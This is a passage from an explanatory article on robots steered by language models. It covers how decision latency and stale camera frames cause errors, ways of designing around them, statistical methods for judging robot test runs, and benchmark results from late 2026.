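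Thea's design could enforce such a rule. Wang and colleagues put any rule they don't trust the model to follow into a hook, which is code that runs automatically before or after a tool call. A hook on the "place" command could block the command if the time since the robot last saw the table exceeded a limit.

However, the hook would have to account for what the robot is carrying. The DFKI robot could not inspect a table while holding the open box without tipping the multimeter out, so a rule that forced it to look just before every placement would have caused an accident. For that task, the check should come before the "pick" command, and the time limit has to be long enough for the robot to fetch the box and bring it back.

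## When feedback arrives late

A robot can act on outdated information even if it looks again before acting, because the scene can change while the model processes the new image. A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second covers five metres during a ten-second turn. If someone steps into its path after the first metre, the model won't receive that information until the next turn.

### How long a turn takes

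Berman and colleagues did not formally study delay in their July 2026 tests, but their logs allow rough estimates. Without reasoning, a text-only turn took 2 to 8 seconds, and a turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15. With high reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds and sometimes as long as three minutes. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without reasoning, the models sent 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

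Newer models still take seconds to respond. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, October 2026) timed eight models as they steered a simulated robot through city streets by choosing from 16 listed actions. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, November 2026) timed GPT-6 Astra and the VLA π0.5 on the same simulated tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra had to work out the robot's movements as numbers.

| Task | Model | Seconds per decision |
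|---|---|---|
| Choosing a listed action | Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Choosing a listed action | GPT-6 Astra | 6.6 |
| Choosing a listed action | Grok 4.6 | 40.4 |
| Setting movements as numbers | GPT-6 Astra | 31.9 |
| Setting movements as numbers | π0.5 | 0.11 |

GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long when it had to calculate the movement. Its times also varied from task to task, with the middle half between 4.8 and 46.8 seconds. On the hardest city routes, Fable 5.1 took 5.8 seconds per response at its default reasoning effort and 51.9 at the maximum. A builder therefore has to measure a model's delay on the robot's own task rather than look it up.

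One decision may involve several calls, because the model can ask for a depth reading or another view before it moves.

The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) estimates the total time for a decision as T ≈ N × (model time + tool time + network time), where N is the number of calls.

Three calls would take 22.5 seconds if each needed 6 seconds of model time, 1 second of tool time and half a second of network time. A builder can reduce the number of calls by letting the model request several readings at once. Running a smaller model on the robot removes the network time, but a smaller model is usually less capable.

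A model's response time can understate the delay. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on video games and distinguished response time from action age, the time from the observation until the command takes effect. Action age can be longer because a response may have to wait until the game, or a robot's controller, next accepts a command. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model observed the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to respond, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it had already moved down a square. Turning left then took it into a fatal obstacle.

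### How delay turns correction into error

A slow loop can still be accurate. If the harness takes a picture after the robot has stopped, the picture stays correct until something moves. Problems arise when feedback on the model's commands arrives late, perhaps because the camera software returns a stored frame or the harness takes the picture before the robot has finished turning.

In a made-up example, a robot is standing 60 degrees away from its intended heading, and every picture shows the heading one turn earlier. The table gives the error in degrees at each turn, depending on how much of the visible error the model corrects:

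| Turn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects all of it | 60 | 0 | −60 | −60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Corrects half | 60 | 30 | 0 | −15 | −15 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Corrects a quarter | 60 | 45 | 30 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 3.8 |

In the first row, the model orders a 60-degree correction and the robot turns to the right heading. The next picture still shows an error of 60 degrees, as if the command had failed. The model repeats it, and the robot ends up 60 degrees off on the other side. The third picture shows the moment when the heading was right, so the model does nothing. The robot keeps swinging and never settles, although every command was correct for the picture the model saw.

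If x(t) is the error at turn t and K is the fraction corrected, the error follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−1)

To find out when it dies away, try a solution in which the error is multiplied by the same number λ at every turn. This gives λ² − λ + K = 0, so

λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4K))/2

For K between 0 and ¼, both values of λ are positive and below 1, and the error shrinks without lasting oscillation. Above ¼, they are complex numbers of size √K, so the error swings from side to side, and the swings change in size by a factor of about √K per turn. The error therefore dies away only if 0 < K < 1. At K = 1 the swings stay the same size, and at K = 1.2 they grow by about 10% per turn.

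With an up-to-date picture, the limit would be 2 instead of 1, and a full correction would remove the error in one turn. Longer delays require smaller corrections, because the limit falls to about 0.62 when the picture is two turns old and 0.45 when it is three.

K also depends on the robot. If the floor or the motors make it turn 20% further than ordered, a full correction has a K of 1.2. Correcting by half leaves room for such errors, but it takes more corrections.

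A better solution is to account for commands whose effects the picture doesn't yet show. When the second picture shows 60 degrees, the harness can add the note "a 60-degree correction has run since this picture". The model then predicts an error of zero and waits for confirmation. If the robot turned only two-thirds as far as ordered, the errors would be 60, 20, 20, 6.7 and 6.7 degrees, with the model waiting one step after each correction. This works only if the harness records when the camera took each picture and when each command ran.

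### What a paused simulator hides

Many robot simulators pause while the model generates a response. Berman and colleagues did this in their balancing tests because slow responses alone would otherwise have made many attempts fail. They wanted to estimate what the models could do with faster responses. The results help with that, but they don't show that the same models could balance a real robot today.

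The hidden time can be long. The survey cites a measurement on RoboDojo, the two-armed robot benchmark, in which 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion took an average of 55 minutes of computation. This delay makes moving blocks on a table slow, and it makes handling objects on a moving conveyor impossible.

Xu and colleagues ran eight models on the same 36 crowded routes with the world paused during decisions and with it running:

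| | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run while the model was thinking | 0 | 34.3 |
| Collisions per run while the robot was acting | 3.3 | 6.4 |

Total collisions rose twelvefold with the delay, even though the first row shows no harm. That figure probably overstates the danger. Most of the increase came while the robot was waiting for a command, when simulated pedestrians could walk into it. Real pedestrians would often step around a waiting robot. The simulator could also count one long contact several times.

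The near doubling of collisions during the robot's own actions is better evidence that the models were acting on old pictures. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the instructions for the running world encouraged shorter moves, which probably meant more moves and so more chances to hit something.

Pausing the world can also change which model looks best. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions in the paused world, but Fable 5.1 had the fewest when the world kept moving. Grok 4.6 went from relatively few collisions in the paused world to the most in the moving one.

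Pan and colleagues found a larger reversal in their games. They compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses from listed options in about half a second. Sol did better in five of the six games when the games paused for each decision. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Jev's score is still low, so responding quickly wasn't enough to play well.

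For robots, the broadest comparison comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, a November test of AI coding agents on simulated robots. It included 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents, each run once with the world paused and once in real time:

| Model | Solved with the world paused | Solved in real time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 5 |
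| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 |

With one attempt per task, chance could explain GPT-6 Astra's drop, but it is less likely to explain Argon's. The real-time version also sometimes gave the agent extra time, because the simulated world ran at a fixed fraction of real speed when a task needed too much computing power.

A simulator can include the delay without running in real time. *Roboclock* (2026) measures how long the model takes to produce an action and advances the simulated world by that amount before the action takes effect. It excludes the time spent on simulation and rendering, so a slow computer doesn't make the robot look worse.

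Replacing a slow model with a fast copy may solve only part of the problem of running in real time. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) used a game and a simulated conveyor to study small, fast models trained to imitate slower decision-makers. The small models made worse decisions in the situations their own actions led to. On one computer, this hurt performance about as much as delay did.

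### Stopping to think, and moving in short steps

The simplest remedy is for the robot to stop, take a picture and wait for the model's answer. The cost is time. Suppose a robot has to walk 20 metres down a corridor and each decision takes 10 seconds:

| How it moves | Total time | Farthest it gets from where it took the picture it is acting on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s without stopping | 50 s | 10 m |
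| 0.1 m/s without stopping | 210 s | 2 m |
| 0.5 m/s, stopping every 2 m | 140 s | 2 m |
| 0.5 m/s, stopping every metre | 240 s | 1 m |

The first figure in the last column is 10 metres because the robot keeps following a command based on an old picture until the next command arrives. It covers five metres while the model thinks and another five while carrying out the resulting command. For the same reason, walking slowly without stopping takes longer than walking at normal speed with stops, for the same distance of two metres.

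Stopping works well for a robot arm at a table where nothing else moves. It works less well in a busy street, as the collisions in Xu and colleagues' simulation suggest, and it doesn't work at all when a pan is about to boil over. Long waits also occupy the robot and the person supervising it. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* limited its trials on eight real platforms by time instead of steps, normally to 60 minutes. At 32 seconds per decision, an hour allows at most about 113 decisions, before counting time spent moving.

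Short, bounded actions limit how far the robot can go on old information. They matter most when the model commands a speed. If "forward at 0.5 metres a second" stays in force until the next command, the robot keeps moving until the model responds. If the harness cancels the command after two seconds, the robot stops after about a metre, however long the model takes. According to the survey, developers rarely specify what a robot should do while it waits for the model, such as hold its position, continue or retreat. The software beneath the model has to enforce that choice, since the model can't send a new command until it has finished computing.

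But short steps require more decisions. In the city tests, Inkling took 26 seconds per response, four times as long as GPT-6 Astra, but had about the same number of collisions (21.9 per run against 22.4). It chose longer moves and needed 38.5 decisions per run, compared with Astra's 51.7. Grok 4.6 responded slowly, made short moves and had 59.5 collisions. Across the eight models, average response time multiplied by average number of decisions predicted collisions better than response time alone. Eight models are too few to establish a general rule, but a builder who shortens every step should check how much waiting this adds.

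### A faster controller beneath the model

A controller can handle the fast part of the job while the model decides where to go. How much the model's delay matters then depends on what the model commands. Berman and colleagues tested several levels:

| What the model supplies | When the robot needs it | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the motors of a legged robot | About 83 times a second | With the simulator paused, Opus 4.6 could balance the four-legged Go2 but not make it stand up |
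| Movements of a robot arm's hand | Before each movement | Models completed 0–5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| Walking speeds for a trained controller | When the robot should change course | Mythos Preview had the best navigation score, 54.1 out of 100 |
| A control program | Before the run, and again if the model revises it | Three Claude models balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds |

The tasks differ, so the results can't be compared across rows. They do show why a language model is too slow to issue motor commands but fast enough to set walking speeds.

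The models had trouble placing and closing the hand precisely, which probably explains their low scores with the arm better than delay does. Berman and colleagues left the simulator running, since an arm fixed to a table can wait without falling over, and the models received new images and force readings after every movement. Each model had 200 trials, and Mythos Preview, the best of them, completed 11. Opus 4.6 rarely finished the task, but it was much more likely than Opus 4 or 4.1 to reach and grasp the right object. Espinola and colleagues' October results with GPT-6 Astra show that these figures no longer describe the best models.

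A fast walking controller can keep a robot from falling, but it won't stop the robot from walking into the wrong room. The builder also has to provide a way to handle urgent events. The survey describes AESOP, a 2024 system that runs a fast detector on the robot and calls a language model only when something looks unusual. GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average to assess an anomaly, so the robot kept safe fallback manoeuvres available in the meantime.

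The controller can also be a VLA, which reacts quickly but leaves the language model to decide when to overrule it.

### Code the model writes in advance

A model can write a program that reads the sensors and responds to them, instead of choosing every movement itself. The model's delay then matters when it writes or revises the program, but the program can run as fast as the robot needs.

Agents use programs to control the robot when time is short. Wang and colleagues sampled attempts from their exam and found that agents controlled the robot directly in 61% of attempts when the world paused and the agents had only the robot's sensors. In real time, agents used a program in 97% of attempts, and in most of these the program ran the whole control loop.

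In a simulated football match between humanoid robots, agents that had to write the robots' gait by hand lost or drew all 20 matches, 8 of them in real time. When given a graphics processor and training software, most agents trained a controller instead, and four of these attempts won, one of them in real time. This version of the task also included an example of how to train, so the extra computing power may not be the only reason for the wins.

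Writing code for robots has become fast. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to program a commercial robot dog in June 2026. Its tasks included connecting to the camera and the laser range sensor, writing a program for manual control and detecting a beach ball. Opus 4.7 took about 9.5 minutes on the four tasks that two human teams had completed in August 2025. The team with help from an older Claude model had taken 181 minutes, and the team without AI had taken 361.

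Opus 4.7 couldn't write a program that brought the ball back. The robot got into position behind the ball but didn't control it well enough when pushing. People steering by hand had learned to nudge the ball, see how far it had gone off course and adjust the next push. Because Opus 4.7's program did the steering, slow responses from the model probably don't explain the failure. The program needed a better rule for correcting errors. A researcher with more robotics experience successfully programmed the task, so the robot was capable of it.

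Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested a similar division of labour with a drone in mid-2026. The drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and turned each into a simulated test, together called Drone-Bench:

1. Reconstruct: build a map of the office from video.
2. Localize: work out the drone's position on the map from its camera.
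3. Navigate: plan and fly a path between rooms, checking the position throughout.
4. Detect: find the person in the video, using a reference photo.
5. Follow: keep the person in view at a steady distance.

Models submitted code for each of the five parts, and Andon Labs compared it with algorithms its team had developed with coding agents. Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, matched or beat this baseline on every part except reconstruction, counting its best result in ten runs. Its average result reached the baseline on only three parts.

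On a real drone, Fable 5's code followed a person more closely than the baseline did, but it also flew the drone into a wall it had misidentified as a doorway. The code could react quickly to new observations, but its map was wrong, and that error carried over into localization and navigation. The tests used slow flight in a single office, so they don't show how the code would perform at higher speed.

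Code written in advance can also fail on cases its author didn't expect. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot in October, in two tests of 20 fixed scenes each. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object into a container, and in the harder one it had to choose the right object and container from several.

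| How GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| It wrote a program for detecting objects and planning movements | 60% | 30% |
| It chose ready-made movements from text descriptions | 25% | – |
| It chose movements from camera images as the task went on | – | 90% |

The program was good at finding the right object but nearly always failed on unusually shaped ones, such as clamps. When GPT-6 Astra looked at the scene and chose the movements itself, it could respond to shapes that nobody had planned for. With 20 scenes, a gap between 30% and 90% is too large to be due to chance.

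Direct control needed adjustments for the model's latency, and each episode cost about $5. The objects in these tests stayed still until the robot touched them, so a slow decision could still be a good one. Toropov suggests combining programs written by a language model with end-to-end control. A builder's choice depends partly on whether the situation is more likely to change quickly or to be unfamiliar.

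### Thinking while moving

A robot can save time if the model plans the next action while the current one is still under way. If a movement takes 8 seconds and planning takes 10, each turn takes 18 seconds when they run in sequence but only 10 when they overlap. The robot still has to wait if the movement finishes before the planning does.

*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) measured this limit with voice assistants that begin to reason while the user is still speaking. A small, fast model could finish reasoning before the user finished speaking on 88% of a set of maths problems, compared with 52% for a larger, slower one. A robot's movements set a similar time limit, so a model that needs 30 seconds to reason gains little by doing so during a two-second reach.

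Overlapping also brings back the delay from the rotation example. The model has to start from a picture taken before the current movement ends, so it can't see the result. If the harness doesn't list the commands still running, the model may correct the same error twice. If it does, the model can predict where the movement should end, but the prediction fails if the gripper slips or someone moves the object. The robot therefore needs to check the scene again before its next action, at least when a mistake would be hard to undo. According to the survey, overlapping a model's deliberation with a robot's movements has not been tested.

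A model can also learn to make better choices despite a delay. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on recorded runs in their simulated city, with a fixed three-second delay before every action. On maps that weren't in the training data, the trained model reached the destination in 87.5% of runs and had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres of progress. Without this training, the same model under the same delay reached the destination in 25% of runs and had 17.8 collisions per 100 metres. Each result comes from only 32 runs, and part of the training data came from an expert program that had access to the pedestrians' speeds.

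Pan and colleagues moved the slow thinking to the time between games, when GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's mistakes, tried corrections in a paused copy and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow. Sol took no part in the games themselves. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games. A large model could use the time between a robot's tasks in the same way, although games are much easier to pause and replay than work in a kitchen.

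## Testing whether the loop is reliable

Work in a kitchen is hard to replay, so every physical test run takes time and wears the robot. A builder can get the most from a limited number of runs with a procedure like this:

1. Write down the task, the starting positions, the time limit and the rule for success before the first run.
2. Have a person or a separate sensor judge the outcome, without relying on the agent's report.
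3. Choose the number of runs in advance, or use a method designed for stopping early.
4. Remove one source of feedback at a time, such as depth or the history, and rerun the same starting scenes.
5. Add one fault or delay at a time, again on the same scenes.
6. Record the decisions, time, cost and damage of every run, including the failures.

### The success rule and the judge

A success rule can be too strict or too lax, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives an example of each from published benchmarks. One task asks a robot to put three condiments in a box. The automatic check fails the robot if the soy sauce or the vinegar is lying on its side, although nobody told the robot to keep the bottles upright. In a bacon-cooking task, the simulator counts bacon as cooked once it has exceeded a certain temperature, so burnt bacon also counts. The rule also doesn't require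 the robot to turn off the stove.

A check of the final state also misses what went wrong along the way. The same researchers built a simulated apartment and gave GPT-6 Astra household requests with no demonstrations. While putting away groceries, the robot opened the refrigerator for the milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes, though it was closed by the end. The researchers propose rules with deadlines that cover the whole run, such as closing an open refrigerator within a minute. They also propose monitoring for some time after the agent declares it has finished, because an egg left on a hot burner can still burn.

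An agent's own report is a poor way to judge whether it succeeded. In one episode on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra moved four eggs into a holder and reported that they were still in place after it withdrew the gripper. The simulator scored the episode as a failure with partial credit. In another episode, a mug's handle overlapped a peg in the camera image, and the model concluded that the mug was hanging there, but the mug ended up on the table.

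In the same study's real-robot trials, a person judged the physical outcome while an operator held an emergency stop. An AI judge would be cheaper, but the researchers cite vision-language success detectors that reached at most 60% balanced accuracy on assembly tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures caught, so guessing scores 50%.

### What a handful of runs can show

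Suppose a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 runs. Its true success rate may be well below 95%, because a less reliable robot could have had a lucky day. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The simplest formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), puts the upper end of that range at an impossible 105%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends other methods when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1. One of them is the Wilson interval:

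(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. It gives these ranges:

| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 11 | 0–26% |
| 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
| 8 of 10 | 49–94% |
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| 61 of 100 | 51–70% |

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs each robot controller ten times per task. It treats the result for each task as a rough indication and recommends at least 100 runs before drawing conclusions about a single task.

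Ten successes in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A robot that succeeds only 80% of the time still has an 11% chance of achieving them. A single failure in ten runs is also no reason to reject a robot, since one that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of completing all ten. To show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 95%, a builder needs 59 successes without a failure, or 299 to show that it is at least 99%.

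These figures assume that the runs are independent. A robot that works through a list of jobs without a reset breaks this assumption, because a box left in the way during the second job can spoil the next five. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, warns that treating such jobs as separate trials understates the uncertainty. If a robot does ten jobs in each of ten runs, and results within a run have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 jobs contain about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 27 independent ones.

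### Comparing two versions

Telling two versions of a loop apart takes more runs than measuring one. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs each version needs is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True success rates | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
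| 60% and 90% | about 30 |
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |

(*Physical AI* gives 356 for the last case.) At half an hour per run, comparing a version that succeeds 80% of the time with one that succeeds 90% of the time would take 200 hours of robot time.

The difference between nine and eight successes in ten trials, as in several of Agent2Act's component tests, is too small to show which system is better. Two identical systems that each succeed 85% of the time would get different counts in about three of every four such comparisons. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. In one of its examples, a policy leads another by 18 percentage points after 20 runs each, but still has a more than one-in-ten chance of being the worse of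 the two.

Running both versions from the same starting scenes makes a comparison more efficient, since easy and hard scenes then affect both equally. Only scenes where the two versions get different results help show which is better. If the removed component made no real difference, five such scenes would all favour the same version 6% of the time by chance, and six would do so 3% of the time. One or two such scenes are therefore too few to show which version is better. Running the unmodified version twice also helps, because it shows how often results change when the loop stays the same.

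An ordinary significance test is unreliable if the tester stops as soon as one version looks better. When two versions are equally good, someone who applies a 5% test after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result will still find a difference about 14% of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced STEP, a test that controls the error rate while letting the tester look at results as they come in. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, which can need fewer runs because they distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

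### Adding faults and delays

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to inject faults one at a time. In September, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra pick up a named object in simulation, using the same eight layouts for every fault. They did not tell the model what had changed, but one of the faults, reversing the axes, also changed the position limits in its tool description.

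| What the researchers changed | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Camera images upside down | 8 |
| Camera images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Only the right wrist camera | 3 |
| Each movement ended about 10 cm off, in a random direction | 3 |
| Direction of the coordinate axes reversed | 4 |

The first row is misleading because the researchers chose these eight layouts from those the model had already solved. If the model normally solved such layouts 85% of the time, a second run of all eight with no fault would still include at least one failure 73% of the time. The two scores of 6 may therefore be ordinary variation, but the scores of 3 and 4 are much harder to explain that way. A builder can avoid this problem by choosing the scenes before any runs and rerunning the unmodified loop alongside each fault.

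The model's notes help explain its successes. In one successful run with reversed axes, it wrote that it had got forward and back the wrong way round, which suggests that it had learned from the result. A success rate alone doesn't show whether the model learned from its mistakes or just kept trying until something worked.

Delay needs a separate test because a simulator that pauses while the agent chooses an action hides its effects. The builder can delay every camera frame by one second, then by five, while the robot and its surroundings keep moving. Comparing the failure rates shows how much delay the loop tolerates. It's also worth testing silent faults, such as a frozen frame or a skill that reports success after doing nothing, and recording how many turns pass before the agent responds.

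### Time, money and damage

Two loops with the same success rate may differ greatly in how much time and how many tokens they use. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than 97% of the time on LIBERO-Long++, a simulated benchmark of long tasks. Each episode took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, which the researchers price at roughly a dollar.

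Failed attempts cost money as well, so the useful figure is

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate

Playground, which evaluates robot software, reports that the best language model in November fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens, which implies about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt, since nine in ten attempts failed.

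Some failures also damage the robot. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their real-robot tests after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which broke equipment, though nobody was hurt. In the October trials on real platforms, finger joints stalled under load during repeated grasps until the hand reached 62 °C, and an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. A test log should include collisions, protective stops, motor temperatures and dropped objects. If damage ends a test early, the builder should report that too, because leaving out the cancelled runs would make the robot look safer than it is.

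### Scores in late 2026

A year earlier, robots controlled by language models did badly on a much simpler test. In Butter-Bench, researchers used leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, to steer a robot to fetch butter from another room. No model scored above 40%, while people scored close to 100%, according to the newsletter In the Loop. One model repeatedly drove the robot down a flight of stairs.

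Artificial Analysis published one of the most recent tests, AA-Robotics-Sim, on 25 November 2026, a month after a preview with physical robot arms in its lab. A model practises on five scenes for each of the ten humanoid tasks, then attempts ten new scenes with only its own notes and code to draw on.

| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
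| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

If all the episodes were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain Astra's lead over Fable. But the ten scored episodes of a task all start from the same notes, so one good idea during practice can improve all ten results. Repeating the practice as well as the scored episodes would show how much this matters.

Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model always completed the walking task. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks. No model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine, and only 5 of 90 dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack.

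Results on real arms vary just as much. RoboCurve, a group that tests robot control, ran GPT-6 Astra 20 times on each of several tasks in September. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the model put a red block in a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess only twice. In the October trials on real platforms, the same model succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. These samples are small, but the gaps are too wide to be due to chance.

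XDOF, a company that builds robot infrastructure, tests models on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot. Six identical workstations together run each task 30 times, for 480 trials in a day, and people mark failed grasps and collisions. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% two months later with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on 17 November. With this many trials, the improvement is far larger than chance would produce. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 valid attempts.

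Scores mean little without the conditions behind them. GPT-6 Astra has had at least four very different results on RoboDojo:

| Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations, at most 100 model calls | 22.5% |
| Demonstrations, plus a trained policy proposing movements | 49.2% |
| The Auriga harness | 57.7% |
| Demonstrations, and up to ten times the usual number of steps | 81.9% |

The last figure, 81.9%, comes from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, where raising the step limit alone roughly tripled the success rate. The extra steps let the model correct its mistakes, but episodes took more than three hours on average. On a real robot, those hours would mean more wear and more chances to break something, so the figure is better evidence of what the model can do with plenty of time than of how reliable it would be at work.

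### How fast the scores are rising

Playground combines many benchmarks into one rating. A system that leads a rival by d points has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of outscoring it on the same benchmark. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra led π0, the leading controller of October 2024, by about 800 points, or odds of 100 to 1. The leading system's odds of outscoring π0 had doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

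Those odds describe how often one system beats another, not how often it succeeds. Playground also tracks the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, on five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months.

Playground projects that if the recent pace lasts another year, the best system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection extends an exponential trend from only three months of data, and much of the jump came from two models released within eight days of each other. Playground also sells evaluations, so it benefits when developers believe that robot scores are changing quickly. Still, the doubling on Ember-0 in a different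 company's tests on real arms also suggests rapid improvement.

### General models against trained controllers

Roboticists disagree about whether such models will replace controllers trained specifically for robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, interviewed people on both sides in October. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks it "totally possible" for one large model to handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, does not expect Astra to "just take over everything", arguing that it is too slow and doesn't react well to sudden changes. A model of that size also can't run on the robot, so a robot that loses its internet connection would have to fall back on a smaller local model.

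October's results on RoboColiseum, the simulated benchmark that Huang and colleagues used to compare four language models, support both sides. The table gives the best score of either kind among the leading systems, out of 1:

| Track | Best general model | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Manipulation | 0.47 | 0.66 |
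| Robustness to changed conditions | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.78 |

All four language models scored lower than every trained policy in the comparison on the manipulation track, which includes pouring, scooping and using two arms together. These tasks require physical skill as well as knowing what to do. Each language model ran only once per case, so small gaps between them, such as the overall gap of 0.003 between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, don't show which model is better.

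RoboDojo showed a similar split a month earlier, with far more trials. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra 50 times on each of 42 tasks and compared it with 40 trained policies. Astra had the highest average success rate, at 22.5%, followed by the best trained policy, DM0.5, at 19.3%. Astra succeeded in 31% of trials on open-ended tasks, compared with 2% for DM0.5, but on precision tasks it succeeded in 4%, compared with 17% for DM0.5. Astra never managed to insert tubes, which DM0.5 did in 59% of trials. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of trials, while no trained policy reached 1%. Neither kind of controller was reliable across all the tasks, and a builder who chose by average success rate would get the worse option for many of them.

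The two kinds of system also received different help. Only the language models got a written description of each task and its scoring stages, while the trained policies had learned from robot data. In the same study, GPT-5.5 succeeded in less than 1% of trials with the same interface, so the result is stronger evidence about one model than about language models in general.

The sceptics' strongest evidence came from tasks that need precise contact. In a November pilot for *VICTR* (2026), which presents a trained robot policy, GPT-6 Astra put a square onto a peg in 20% of attempts and never completed a sorting task. The researchers concluded that Astra plans well but that robot-specific policies are still better at carrying out movements. However, they were testing a rival to their own method and used an older version of Astra. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in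 the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds on them have risen 21-fold since then. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's overall index.

It is unclear whether the two leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, should count as general models. Across 21 language models, Playground finds that skill at coding usually predicts skill at controlling robots, but these two do much better than their coding scores would suggest. The company believes that the labs have trained them specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this. If it is right, their training resembles that of the first VLA, RT-2, which Google researchers made in 2023 by training an existing language model with vision on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The dispute would then be more about how large the trained model should be and where it should run than about whether robots need special training.

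Builders can combine different kinds of controllers. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robot company Galbot, combined GPT-6 Astra with the VLA π0.5 and reached 48% on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Over 50 trials, the combination used 625 million tokens, compared with 1.13 billion when Astra controlled every movement.
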